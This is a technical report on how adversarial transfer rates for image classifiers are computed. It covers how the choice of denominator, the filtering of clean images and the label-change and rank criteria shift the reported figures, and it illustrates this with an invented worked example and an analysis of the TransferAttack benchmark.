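# How denominators, image filters and sample choice change measured adversarial transfer rates

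## What a transfer rate counts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For an image classifier, the alteration is a faint pattern across the pixels. A person still sees the same object, but the classifier returns a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that an image altered to fool one neural network often fools a second, even one with a different design or different training images. Researchers call this transfer, and an adversarial transfer rate is the percentage of altered images that transfer.

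Transfer matters in practice because many attack methods need access to the model's internals. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send in images and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual workaround, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, makes white-box adversarial examples on it, and then uses them against the model they want to fool. The source model, which many papers call the surrogate or substitute, is the one on which the attacker makes the images. The target model, or victim, is the separate classifier that receives them.

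"The percentage of altered images for which it happens" can be calculated in several ways. It could be a percentage of all the images, or only of those that the target model classified correctly before they were altered. "Happens" could mean any wrong label, a changed label, or one particular label. Authors choose differently, and their choices can change the rate by more than twenty percentage points even when the models, images and perturbations are the same.

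The transfer rate also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it returns a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. This label is called the target class, which is unrelated to the target model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports both rates, dividing each by the number of images in the whole data set. The untargeted rate counts images whose predicted label differs from the true label, and the targeted rate counts images whose predicted label equals the target class. Since the target class is never the true one, every targeted success is also an error, so on any one set of adversarial images the targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate and can be far lower. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen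 and colleagues (2016) studied classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that targeted examples made by existing methods almost never caused a second model to return the chosen label.

### From clean image to verdict

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares a large number of attacks under one protocol, which is fairly typical of current transfer experiments. The protocol starts with 1,000 clean images, each with a true label and, for targeted attacks, a target class. The source model is usually ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The attack alters each image using only the source model's gradients.

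The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y its true label and x′ the adversarial image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the source model's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

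Later attacks take many small steps instead of one, recompute the gradient after each, and clip the result so that no pixel value differs by more than ε from the clean image. Wang and colleagues set ε at 16/255, or 16 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. They use a step size of 1.6/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks, which only push the source's output away from the true label, and 300 for targeted attacks, which push it towards a target class.

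The experimenter then shows the finished image to the target model, which played no part in making it, and compares the predicted label with the true one (or, for a targeted attack, with the target class). Wang and colleagues repeat this step on three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (a newer family of image models) and five defences, so one batch of adversarial images yields a separate rate for each.

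Part of that row, for untargeted attacks made on ResNet-50, shows that success on the source model is only loosely connected to success on other models. The iterated fast gradient sign method caused errors on 99.6% of images on ResNet-50, 36.5% on VGG-16 (another convolutional network) and 7.5% on the transformer ViT. Adding momentum, which carries over a decaying sum of earlier gradients, barely changed the ResNet-50 rate, at 99.9%, but raised the rate to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT. The one-step method reached only 49.2% on ResNet-50 but 54.6% on VGG-16, so VGG-16 must get some images wrong that ResNet-50 gets right. Some of VGG-16's errors, though, may be ones it also makes on the clean images.

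Wang and colleagues' formula averages over every image in the batch, including failed attempts. If the batch held only successes, the source model's own rate would always be 100%, not 49.2%. Yet their glossary defines an adversarial example as a sample that misleads the model, which seems to exclude failures, and other authors do reserve the term for successes. In this report, an adversarial image is any finished output of an attack, whether or not it fools a model.

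### Four yes-or-no events

Once an untargeted experiment is over, four facts about each image are enough to compute most published rates:

- **CS**: the source model classifies the clean image correctly.
- **CT**: the target model classifies the clean image correctly.
- **WS**: the source model gets the adversarial image wrong.
- **WT**: the target model gets the adversarial image wrong.

N is the number of images in the experiment, and N(CT, WT), for example, is the number on which both CT and WT hold. A transfer rate is one such count divided by another, where the numerator always counts a subset of the images in the denominator. Wang and colleagues use N(WT)/N, the plain error rate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses N(CT, WT)/N(CT), which leaves out every manipulated image that the target detector had already missed. *Toward Reliable Machine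 Unlearning* (2025) divides by N(CS, CT, WS), which makes the rate conditional on a successful attack on the source. These three works appeared within a year of one another, so the field has not settled on a denominator.

Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, define the same four events as sets. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper reports two measures for each pair of models. One is accuracy on the adversarial images, 1 − N(WT)/N. The other is a conditional rate with the same denominator as in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*. One test uses ImageNet200 images, with an ordinary centrally trained network as the source and a federated one as the target. Accuracy is 22.72%, so the error rate is 77.28%, but the conditional rate for the same models and attack is 54.00%.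 Li and colleagues had stopped training both models at about 55% clean accuracy, so the target misclassified nearly half the images even without an attack.

The same name can refer to different formulas. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" in its list of terms as the percentage of images that the target model misclassifies, N(WT)/N. It later defines the same term as the share of examples fooling the source model that also fool the target, N(WS, WT)/N(WS). Both definitions are reasonable, but they describe different quantities.

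The four events do not specify which wrong label a model returned. For a targeted attack, that label determines success, so WT must be replaced by a stricter event, "the target model returns the target class". The specific label also matters for any measure based on changed labels, because a model can change from one wrong label to another.

### How the first papers counted

The disagreement goes back to the first work on adversarial images. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images on each of several small networks that read handwritten digits, fed them to all the other networks, and reported the proportion that each one misclassified, N(WT)/N. They tuned the perturbations until the source misclassified every image, so WS always held, but CT did not always hold because the targets misclassified some of the clean images too. One linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the images made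 on another linear classifier and 21.2% of the clean images, a difference of only 1.5 percentage points. To their credit, they reported the clean error rates and also the errors that random noise causes.

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues asked instead whether two models that both misclassify an image choose the same wrong label. They took adversarial images that had fooled a deep network and showed them to two simpler classifiers. A softmax classifier (a linear model) gave the deep network's wrong label 54.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns, did so 16.0% of the time. They noted that these figures mostly reflected how often each model erred at all. When they counted only the images on which both models were wrong, the agreement rose to 84.6% and 54.3%. The new denominator more than tripled the second classifier's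 figure, and this is probably the earliest clear case in this literature of a denominator substantially changing a result.

Several definitions were in print in 2016. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) separated the "success rate", the share of adversarial images that the source misclassifies, from "transferability", the share that the target misclassifies. Its best-known result is a transferability of 84.24% against a digit classifier with 94.97% clean accuracy, hosted by the company MetaMind. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) gave a formal definition that ignores the true label and counts the images whose predicted label on the target model changes under the perturbation. Its experiments instead report the percentage of adversarial images that the target misclassifies. The two criteria agree on images that the target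 classified correctly when clean, since any change of label is then an error, but they can disagree on images that it already misclassified. Papernot and colleagues did not remove those images from the count. Accurate digit classifiers misclassify few clean images, so the mismatch has little effect on the measured rate, but it would have more with a weaker model or a harder data set.

Liu and colleagues tested on 100 ImageNet images, drawn at random from those that all five of their models classified correctly, because they considered transfer between two models less meaningful if the models cannot classify the original image. CS and CT therefore hold for every image in the study. Liu and colleagues reported the target model's accuracy, so a lower number means more transfer. Their 19% for images made on ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16 is an error rate of 81%. For targeted attacks they reported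 a "matching rate", the share of images that the target model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, so a higher number means more transfer. Comparing the 81% error rate with the 84.24% from the MetaMind experiment would not show that the two attacks are about equally transferable, because the experiments used different rules for including images as well as different data sets.

### A worked example

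This example uses invented numbers to show how the counts fit together. Suppose an experimenter runs an untargeted attack on 1,000 images. The source model classifies 800 of the clean images correctly, the target model classifies 750 correctly, and both models are correct on 700. The results after the attack are as follows.

| Clean image (invented data) | Source model after the attack | Images | Target wrong after the attack | Target right after the attack |
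|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | Fooled | 630 | 252 | 378 |
| Both models right | Not fooled | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Only source right | Fooled | 95 | 91 | 4 |
| Only source right | Not fooled | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Only target right | Still wrong | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Neither model right | Still wrong | 150 | 145 | 5 |
| **All images** | | **1,000** | **524** | **476** |

"Fooled" in the second column means that the source was right on the clean image and wrong on the adversarial one, which happens on 630 + 95 = 725 images. WS also includes the 200 images in the "still wrong" rows, where the source was wrong before the attack, so N(WS) is 925. The table has no row for images that the source got wrong when clean and right after the attack. Such images can exist, but an untargeted attack pushes the source away from the true label, so they should be rare, and the example has none.

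The plain error rate ignores everything except the target's verdict on the adversarial images:

N(WT)/N = (252 + 7 + 91 + 4 + 25 + 145)/1,000 = 524/1,000 = 52.4%

The table does not show how the attack affects the 250 images that the target misclassified when they were clean. The attack changes the target's label on 100 of them, and 10 of those changes happen to give the true label. The other 240 of the 250 are still misclassified, and all 240 are among the 524 errors in the rate.

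## Error rate, fooling rate and the target's ordinary mistakes

Those 240 images make up nearly half of the 524 errors, so a reader who takes 52.4% as a measure of the attack credits it with many mistakes that the target model makes anyway. A reader who also knows the target's clean accuracy can roughly separate those mistakes from the ones the attack causes.

### Splitting the error rate

Every error on an adversarial image falls either on an image that the target classified correctly when clean or on one that it already got wrong. Four quantities describe the split:

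- **E** is the error rate, N(WT)/N.
- **a** is the target's clean accuracy, N(CT)/N.
- **s** is the target-correct rate, N(CT, WT)/N(CT): of the images that the target got right when clean, the share that it gets wrong after the attack.
- **r** is the share of the already misclassified images that the target still gets wrong after the attack.

Images that were right when clean contribute a·s to the error rate, and images that were already wrong contribute (1 − a)·r. Adding them gives

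E = a·s + (1 − a)·r

In the worked example, a is 0.75. The target misclassifies 252 + 7 + 25 = 284 of the 750 images it originally classified correctly, so s is 37.9%. It still misclassifies 240 of the other 250, so r is 96%. These two groups of errors are 28.4% and 24.0% of all images, which gives a total error rate of 52.4%.

An attack that returns the clean image unchanged has s = 0 and r = 1, so its error rate is 1 − a, the target's clean error. For this target, the scale effectively starts at 25% rather than zero. An attack can score below that only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes, which should be uncommon.

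Subtracting s from both sides of the identity gives the gap between the two rates:

E − s = (1 − a)(r − s)

The gap between the two rates is 14.5 percentage points in the example. It grows with the target's clean error and shrinks as the attack gets stronger, so the choice of rate matters most for weak attacks on inaccurate targets and hardly matters for attacks that succeed on nearly every image.

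This can reverse a comparison between two targets. Suppose one target has 95% clean accuracy and a target-correct rate of 40%, another has 70% and 25%, and both keep all their old mistakes. Their error rates are 43.0% and 47.5%, so the second target looks easier to fool, although the attack breaks a much smaller share of the images that target classified correctly without it. Comparing two attacks on one target is safer. If both attacks leave the same share of old mistakes in place, the difference between their error rates is a times the difference between their target-correct rates, so the error rates rank the attacks correctly and only somewhat understate the gap between them.

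### Bounds when a paper gives only the error rate

Many papers report E without s or r. If a is known, the identity can be solved for s:

s = (E − (1 − a)·r)/a

The unknown r lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible s and setting it to 0 gives the highest. Since s is itself a share, any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1:

max(0, (E − (1 − a))/a) ≤ s ≤ min(1, E/a)

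For the worked example, the lower bound is (0.524 − 0.25)/0.75 = 36.5% and the upper bound is 0.524/0.75 = 69.9%. The true value, 37.9%, is close to the lower bound. When neither bound reaches 0 or 1, the interval is (1 − a)/a wide, which depends only on the target's clean accuracy. An error rate of 40% can therefore be quite informative if that accuracy is high, but nearly useless if it is low.

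| Target's clean accuracy | Error rate | Lowest possible target-correct rate | Highest possible target-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| 75% | 40% | 20.0% | 53.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

The federated-learning test by Li and colleagues is among the less informative cases. Its error rate was 77.28% and clean accuracy was about 55%, so the target-correct rate could be anything from roughly 59% to 100%.

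The lower bound is usually the better guess. An untargeted attack is not designed to restore the true label, and with 1,000 classes, a changed label will more often be another wrong class. But r still has to be measured, because the true class often has the second-highest score on a misclassified image, and a small perturbation can sometimes make it the highest.

The value of a must also come from the images in the experiment, because a model's published ImageNet accuracy describes a different and much larger set. Preprocessing also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues shrink their images from 299 × 299 to 224 × 224 pixels before the test, so the right baseline is the target's accuracy on the shrunken clean images. They also recommend the updated ResNet weights in torchvision, a library of pretrained models, because newer training has made those networks more robust. The name "ResNet-50"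 may therefore refer to networks with different clean errors in different papers.

### Changed labels

The label-change rate starts at zero on any target, rather than at 1 − a, because an attack that does nothing changes no labels. It also needs no true labels, so a researcher can compute it on unlabelled photographs.

It differs from the error rate only on images that the target already misclassified. Of the 250 in the worked example, 150 keep their old wrong label after the attack, 90 move to a different wrong label, and 10 move to the true one. The error rate counts the 150 and the 90, whereas the label-change rate counts the 90 and the 10. The label-change rate is therefore

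(284 + 90 + 10)/1,000 = 38.4%

The label-change rate is 14 percentage points below the error rate. This gap is the 150 unchanged mistakes minus the 10 corrected ones, divided by 1,000. The label-change rate exceeds the error rate only when an attack corrects more mistakes than it leaves unchanged.

The label-change rate, 38.4%, is not an estimate of the target-correct rate, 37.9%. The two are close here because the attack changes the label on 40% of the already misclassified images, about the same share as on the correct ones. With real images, the model often has low confidence on those it misclassifies, so their labels probably change more easily, which would push the label-change rate above the target-correct rate. The "successes" in the example also include ten images that the attack changed from misclassified to correctly classified.

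A paper that gives both rates allows much tighter bounds. Call the label-change rate L. The sum E + L counts every newly broken image twice. It counts every already misclassified image at least once, since unchanged mistakes appear in E, corrected ones in L, and moves between wrong labels in both. So E + L is at least 2a·s + (1 − a), and

s ≤ (E + L − (1 − a))/(2a)

In the example, this lowers the upper bound from 69.9% to 43.9% and leaves the lower bound at 36.5%. The interval shrinks from 33 percentage points to about 7 without any image-by-image data.

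### What "fooling rate" has meant

Work on universal perturbations uses the label-change criterion. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image, instead of computing a new one each time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, look for a pattern v, no larger than a set limit, that satisfies

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

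Here k(x) is the label that the model predicts for image x, and 1 − δ is the desired fooling rate. The algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the prediction on an image, the algorithm moves to the next one. Otherwise it finds the smallest addition that would change the prediction, adds it to the pattern, and scales or clips the result back to the size limit. It stops when the share of changed predictions passes 1 − δ. It never uses the true labels.

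Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tested each pattern on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, changing no pixel by more than 10 levels out of 255. A pattern made on VGG-19 changed the predicted label for 77.8% of images on VGG-19 itself, 73.5% on the closely related VGG-16, 58.0% on ResNet-152 and 53.6% on GoogLeNet. They define the measure as the proportion of images whose labels change, but in the abstract they describe images as misclassified, and in their discussion of transfer they conclude that the VGG-19 pattern is likely to make an unknown network misclassify a new image.

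Treating "changed" as "misclassified" is a small step, but it can introduce error. The bounds above also hold with L in place of E, because the share of already misclassified images that change label also lies between 0 and 1. If GoogLeNet had a clean accuracy of 70% (a figure chosen for illustration), a label-change rate of 53.6% would be compatible with any target-correct rate from 33.7% to 76.6%.

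Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on GoogLeNet, universal patterns push most images towards a handful of "dominant" labels. If the model already gives an image a dominant label, the image may well keep it and count as not fooled, even if the label was wrong. If the model had misclassified an image from a dominant class, the pattern may move it to the correct label, and it then counts as fooled. The fooling rates don't show how often either happens.

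Later papers have the same ambiguity. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes these perturbations as causing misclassification, but then defines the fooling rate with the same formula, which counts changed predictions. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) treats "fooling ratio" as another name for attack success rate. For an untargeted attack, this is a wrong-label criterion because it depends on whether the true class still ranks first. The survey by Gu and colleagues contains the two definitions described earlier.

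Applied to the worked example, these definitions give three different answers.

| Where the term appears | What it counts | Rate in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Images whose predicted label changes | 38.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Images on which the true class does not rank first | 52.4% |
| Gu and colleagues, list of terms | Images that the target misclassifies | 52.4% |
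| Gu and colleagues, section on evaluation | White-box successes that the target also misclassifies | 55.5% |

A reader who sees "fooling rate" in a paper has to find the formula, and preferably check the evaluation code too, because the two can differ. In Papernot and colleagues' work, the definition differed from what the experiments measured.

The label-change idea also has a continuous version. Gu and colleagues describe a measure by Liang and colleagues (2021) that uses a loss function to calculate how much the target's output changes between the clean image and the adversarial one. It divides this by the change that a white-box attack, made directly on the target, would produce. A large value means that the attack disturbs the target's output about as much as a white-box attack would. This measure doesn't use the true label either, so the output on the clean image may already have been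 wrong.

### A chosen class, or a lower rank

Ordinary mistakes barely affect the measured success rate of targeted attacks, because a clean error counts as a success only if the model's wrong label is the target class. Suppose a model misclassifies 400 of 1,000 images and spreads its errors evenly over the 999 wrong classes. On average, 0.4 images would be assigned their target class by chance, a rate of 0.04%. Real errors cluster on similar-looking classes, so the accidental rate depends on how the experimenter picked the targets, but it should stay near zero for targets unrelated to the true classes.

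The drawback of a targeted criterion is that it is very strict. If the attacker wants "goldfish" and the model returns another kind of fish, the attack has failed, just as if the model had returned the true label. An untargeted criterion is too lenient, especially on ImageNet, where some classes are close to synonyms. For example, ImageNet has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses". A model that switches from one to the other has made an error under the untargeted criterion, although the attack has achieved little. Such pairs also raise the clean error, since a model can pick the wrong one without any attack.

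Rank-based criteria offer a middle course. A classifier gives every class a score, so one can record where a class stands in the order as well as whether it comes first. Zhang and colleagues call this the interest class rank. The class of interest is the true class for an untargeted attack and the target class for a targeted one. They also use a success rate "at k". An untargeted attack succeeds at k when the true class falls below k-th place, so at k = 1 this is ordinary misclassification, and it gets harder as k rises. For a targeted attack the target class has to reach the top k, which gets easier as k rises. (One sentence in the paper has "larger than or equal to k" for the untargeted rule, which at k = 1 would count every image as a success. The paper's own example, where rank 20 succeeds at k = 10 and fails at k = 30, fits the strict version.)

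For a swap between near-synonyms, the true class would typically drop to second place, so the swap would count as a success at k = 1 and a failure at k = 2. The rank of the true class also shows how far down a successful attack pushes it. Zhang and colleagues made images on ResNet-50 and averaged the rank of the true class on other models over 1,000 images. With a step size of 1/255, the average was only around 15 out of 1,000 classes after 20 steps, and a larger step size brought it to around 40. The true class therefore usually stays fairly near the top, although the mean is sensitive to a few images where the true class ranks very low.

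An untargeted measure still includes the target's ordinary mistakes. If the target misclassifies a clean image, the true class is already ranked second or lower before any attack. But the measure's starting value on clean images falls as k rises, because fewer of them have their true class outside the top five than outside first place.

### A flat column in the TransferAttack benchmark

TransferAttack, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, is a useful example of how ordinary mistakes can affect measured transfer rates, because it applies one metric to more than a hundred attacks and thirteen models. The metric is the plain error rate, which they call "attack success rate". Their glossary defines a benign sample as a clean input that networks can classify correctly, and their formal description of an attack also begins with an image that the target classifies correctly.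 But the formula for the success rate doesn't require this, and they describe no step that removes images the target already misclassifies.

Five of the thirteen columns are for defences. One, labelled AT, is a network that went through adversarial training, which includes adversarial images in the training data so that the network learns to resist them. For AT, Wang and colleagues cite Wong, Rice and Kolter's 2020 work on a faster form of this training. Another, RS, uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

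The following rates are for untargeted attacks generated using ResNet-50. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. I-FGSM repeats that step, and MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM. VMI-FGSM also corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, and MEF searches for perturbations that keep working when the image shifts slightly. Inception-v3 and the transformer Swin have no special defence.

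| Attack | Inception-v3 | Swin | AT | RS | Reported average, 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8% | 19.4% | 40.0% | 26.8% | 30.3% |
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 57.3% | 53.5% | 41.9% | 30.5% | 52.7% |
| MEF | 91.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 41.2% | 77.5% |

Between I-FGSM and MEF, the error rate rises by almost 73 points on Swin and by 8 points on the adversarially trained network. If read literally, the I-FGSM row also implies that the network trained to resist attacks is more than twice as easy to fool as Swin, which has no such protection.

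The obvious explanation is that the adversarially trained network misclassifies a large share of the clean images even without an attack, and that these mistakes make up most of the 40%. One pass over 1,000 clean images would check this, but Wang and colleagues don't report the network's clean error, so its contribution to the 40% can only be inferred.

The column does give a rough upper limit on the clean error. If nearly all of the target's mistakes on clean images survive an attack, its clean error cannot be much above the lowest error rate under any attack. In this column that is 38.4%, for ADA, which trains a generator to produce perturbations. By the same reasoning, clean error hardly mattered with handwritten digits. In the experiments by Papernot and colleagues, a deep network's error rate on images made for other kinds of model went as low as 0.82%, so its clean error was presumably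 below 1% too.

The column gives only an upper limit on the clean error, though, and the clean error could be lower. A perturbation of 16/255 is fairly large, and perhaps any pattern of that size makes this network misclassify about the same number of extra images, whichever attack produced it. The column would then also be flat, but the perturbation would have a real, unspecific effect. Testing the network on images with random noise of the same size would help to distinguish this explanation from the first.

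The choice of explanation greatly affects the target-correct rate. The next table uses three assumed values for the clean error and treats every old mistake as remaining (r = 1). GRA, which averages gradients from the image's neighbourhood, has the highest rate of the gradient-based attacks on this network, at 49.7%.

| Assumed clean error of AT | I-FGSM (reported 39.7%) | MI-FGSM (reported 40.6%) | GRA (reported 49.7%) |
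|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.6% | 25.8% | 37.1% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 28.1% |
| 38% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 18.9% |

If the clean error is 38%, GRA breaks about seven times as many correctly classified images as I-FGSM, although their reported rates differ by only a quarter. I think something like the bottom row is most plausible, because so many weak attacks have reported rates between 39% and 41%, but we can't confirm this from the benchmark alone.

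The column is informative for some attacks. DRA, which first retrains the source model so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data, reaches 70.8% on the adversarially trained network. OPS, which averages over many random transformations and perturbations, reaches 60.9%. If the ceiling of about 38% on clean error is right, clean error cannot explain all of either figure. With a clean error of 38%, DRA would have a target-correct rate of about 53%.

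### What the targeted results add

In 24 of the 25 rows in the benchmark's targeted tables, success on the adversarially trained network is between 0.0% and 0.3%. That is at most three of 1,000 images, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

The contrast is sharpest for attacks that do well elsewhere. L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, has untargeted error rates of 63.2% on the transformer ViT and 48.6% on the adversarially trained network, so the defence appears to help only moderately. Its targeted success rates on the same two models are 41.5% and 0.2%. The targeted version runs for 300 steps instead of 10, so the two sets of rates come from different adversarial images. Still, the comparison fits the view that a good part of the 48.6% has little to do with the attack.

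A near-zero targeted rate on a defended model is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because targeted rates can also be tiny on undefended models. SU, a targeted attack, scores 100% on ResNet-50 but only 0.9% on ViT. A near-zero targeted rate shows that an attack cannot make the model predict a chosen label, but the attack could still cause many untargeted errors.

OPS is the exception among the 25 rows, with a targeted success rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained network. Oddly, defended models also appear easier for OPS to steer than undefended ones. Its rates run from 36.3% to 70.0% on the five defences and from 13.0% to 34.3% on the seven undefended targets. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this, and their comment that all the attacks in that table have limited effect on defences does not fit the OPS results.

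The defence figures for targeted OPS are close to the error rates of middling untargeted attacks in the same columns. SSM, an untargeted attack that alters images in the frequency domain, has 46.0% on AT and 36.5% on RS, against 45.2% and 36.3% for OPS. The OPS entries may count any wrong label instead of the target class, but this is a guess from the pattern of the numbers, and OPS may instead behave differently from the other methods. Until someone reruns the OPS evaluation, the row should not support a general claim in either direction about targeted attacks on defended models.

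### Ordinary mistakes in an average

Benchmarks often average an attack's error rates over several targets. By the identity, the mean of E is the mean of a·s plus the mean of (1 − a)·r. If nearly all the images a target already misclassified stay misclassified under attack, the second term is close to the average clean error of the chosen models. It then adds about the same amount to every attack's score, which preserves the order of the attacks within one benchmark but makes their scores look more alike. Averages from two papers with different targets also start from different baselines.

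In the rows I checked, the averages in TransferAttack equal the mean of all thirteen columns, including ResNet-50, the model on which the attacker made the images. For I-FGSM, ResNet-50 contributes 7.7 of the 27.7 points, the adversarially trained network 3.1 and randomised smoothing 2.0. Almost half of the average therefore comes from one column that does not measure transfer and two that barely change under weak attacks. Over the other ten models, the mean is 19.4% for I-FGSM and 33.0% for MI-FGSM, so momentum multiplies the error rate by 1.7, compared with 1.4 in the reported averages.

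The ResNet-50 column can change how the methods rank, unlike a constant column. The staircase sign method, a variant of I-FGSM that takes the relative sizes of the gradient values into account, has a reported average of 31.4%, just above the 30.3% of one-step FGSM. It ranks higher because it scores 99.8% on ResNet-50, where FGSM scores 49.2%. Without that column, its average is 25.7% and FGSM's is 28.7%, so FGSM transfers better.

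In the targeted tables, OPS and CFM, a method that mixes features of clean images into the source model's calculations, both have a reported average of 37.7%. On the seven undefended targets, CFM averages 47.6% and OPS 23.7%. CFM also scores higher on ResNet-50, so the overall averages are equal only because OPS scores higher in the defence columns, which include its doubtful entries.

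## Keeping only images that the models classify correctly

Readers who have only the published totals must rely on bounds. Experimenters also have each model's prediction on every clean image, so they can exclude images that a model already misclassifies. Studies differ on which models must classify an image correctly: the source, the target, both, or every model in the study.

### The same experiment under three filters

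Filtering on the source, the target or both gives these rates:

source-correct rate = N(CS, WT)/N(CS)

target-correct rate = N(CT, WT)/N(CT)

both-correct rate = N(CS, CT, WT)/N(CS, CT)

The numerator is always the number of remaining images that the target misclassifies after the attack. The rates for the worked example are as follows.

| Images kept | Number kept | Target wrong after the attack | Rate |
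|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 524 | 52.4% |
| Source right when clean | 800 | 252 + 7 + 91 + 4 = 354 | 44.3% |
| Target right when clean | 750 | 252 + 7 + 25 = 284 | 37.9% |
| Both right when clean | 700 | 252 + 7 = 259 | 37.0% |

The source filter drops 200 images, including 150 of the 250 clean images that the target misclassified. The other 100 misclassified images stay in the count. The target filter removes all 250.

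The both-correct rate also leaves out the 50 images that only the target classified correctly. The attack fooled the target on 25 of these, a higher share than among the other 700, so dropping them lowers the rate slightly. With a less accurate source model, this group would be larger, and the target-correct and both-correct rates could differ by much more than a percentage point.

An attacker with no access to the target can apply the source filter, because it requires only the source's predictions. The target's operator would care more about the target-correct rate, which is the share of the target's correct answers that the attack makes wrong. The both-correct rate is probably the most useful for studying why perturbations transfer between networks, since both models classify every image correctly before the attack.

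### The floor under the source-correct rate

An attack that did nothing would still have a source-correct rate of 100/800 = 12.5%, because the target misclassifies 100 of the 800 remaining images without any help. Call this share d, and let b be the both-correct rate. If r is now the share of those 100 images that the target still gets wrong after the attack, then

source-correct rate = (1 − d)·b + d·r

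The same error-rate identity applies here, with 800 images instead of 1,000. In the example, the model misclassified 100 of the 800 images before the attack and still misclassifies 95 of them after it, so the rate is 0.875 × 37.0% + 0.125 × 95% = 44.3%. About 12 of those 44 percentage points come from images the model already got wrong.

The size of d depends on the target's accuracy and on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. The next table changes only the overlap, keeping the source's clean accuracy at 80%, the target's at 75%, b at 37.0% and r at 95%.

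| Overlap of the two models' clean mistakes | Source-correct images that the target already misclassifies | Source-correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| The target misses every image that the source misses | 50 of 800 | 40.6% |
| As in the worked example | 100 of 800 | 44.3% |
| The mistakes are statistically independent | 200 of 800 | 51.5% |
| The models never miss the same image | 250 of 800 | 55.1% |

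The attack breaks the same share of both-correct images in every row, but the source-correct rate varies by more than 14 points. If the mistakes are independent, the source filter doesn't lower the floor below that of the plain error rate, because d equals the target's full clean error of 25%.

This filter therefore makes a target look easier to fool if it is weak or if its natural mistakes differ from the source's. That can bias comparisons of transfer within and between families of networks. Related networks probably share more of their mistakes, so the filter inflates their transfer rates less than those of unrelated pairs. If perturbations also transfer better between related networks, the measured difference will be too small.

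The floor can also create a difference between the two directions of transfer. If the models in the example swap roles, the new target misclassifies 50 of the 750 images that the new source gets right, so the floor is 6.7% instead of 12.5%. An attack with no effect would therefore have measured transfer rates that differ by almost six percentage points between the two directions.

### What an attack does when the source is already wrong

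The target-correct rate has no such floor, but it includes images that the source model misclassified before the attack. The attack has no correct source prediction to change on these images, and its loss function determines how it affects them.

Most untargeted attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the source gives the true class. One of them is MI-FGSM, the momentum attack in the benchmark results above, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It runs for a fixed number of steps without checking the source's prediction, so it treats already misclassified images like any others. The loss still has a gradient on these images. Its derivative with respect to the true class's score (before the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities) is p − 1, which is near zero when the source is confidently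 right but at least a half in size when the source is wrong. The attack therefore pushes a misclassified image even further from its true class, and the result may well fool the target.

Liu and colleagues instead maximised log(1 − p), whose derivative with respect to the same score is −p, so the gradient is close to zero on images that the source model badly misclassifies. This made little difference in their study because they had already excluded such images.

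With a loss that has a cut-off, the attack may do nothing. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* uses an attack called CW-EOT, which tries to make a detector classify a manipulated face as authentic. It minimises the average of

max(m + κ, 0)

over small random rotations, shifts, scalings and noise. Here m is the source detector's score relative to its decision threshold (negative when it classifies the image as authentic), and κ is a safety margin, set to 1. If the source already misses a manipulated image by more than this margin under every sampled transformation, the loss and its gradient are both zero. Unless the attack starts from a random perturbation, the finished "adversarial" image is then just the clean image. If the target detected the manipulation before, it will detect it again, and the target-correct rate counts a failed transfer.

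A source that misses many images can therefore have a low target-correct rate even if its real perturbations transfer well. Suppose a source already misses 30% of the images that the target detects, always by more than the margin, and its perturbations fool the target on 30% of the rest. The target-correct rate is then 0.7 × 30% = 21%, while the both-correct rate is 30%.

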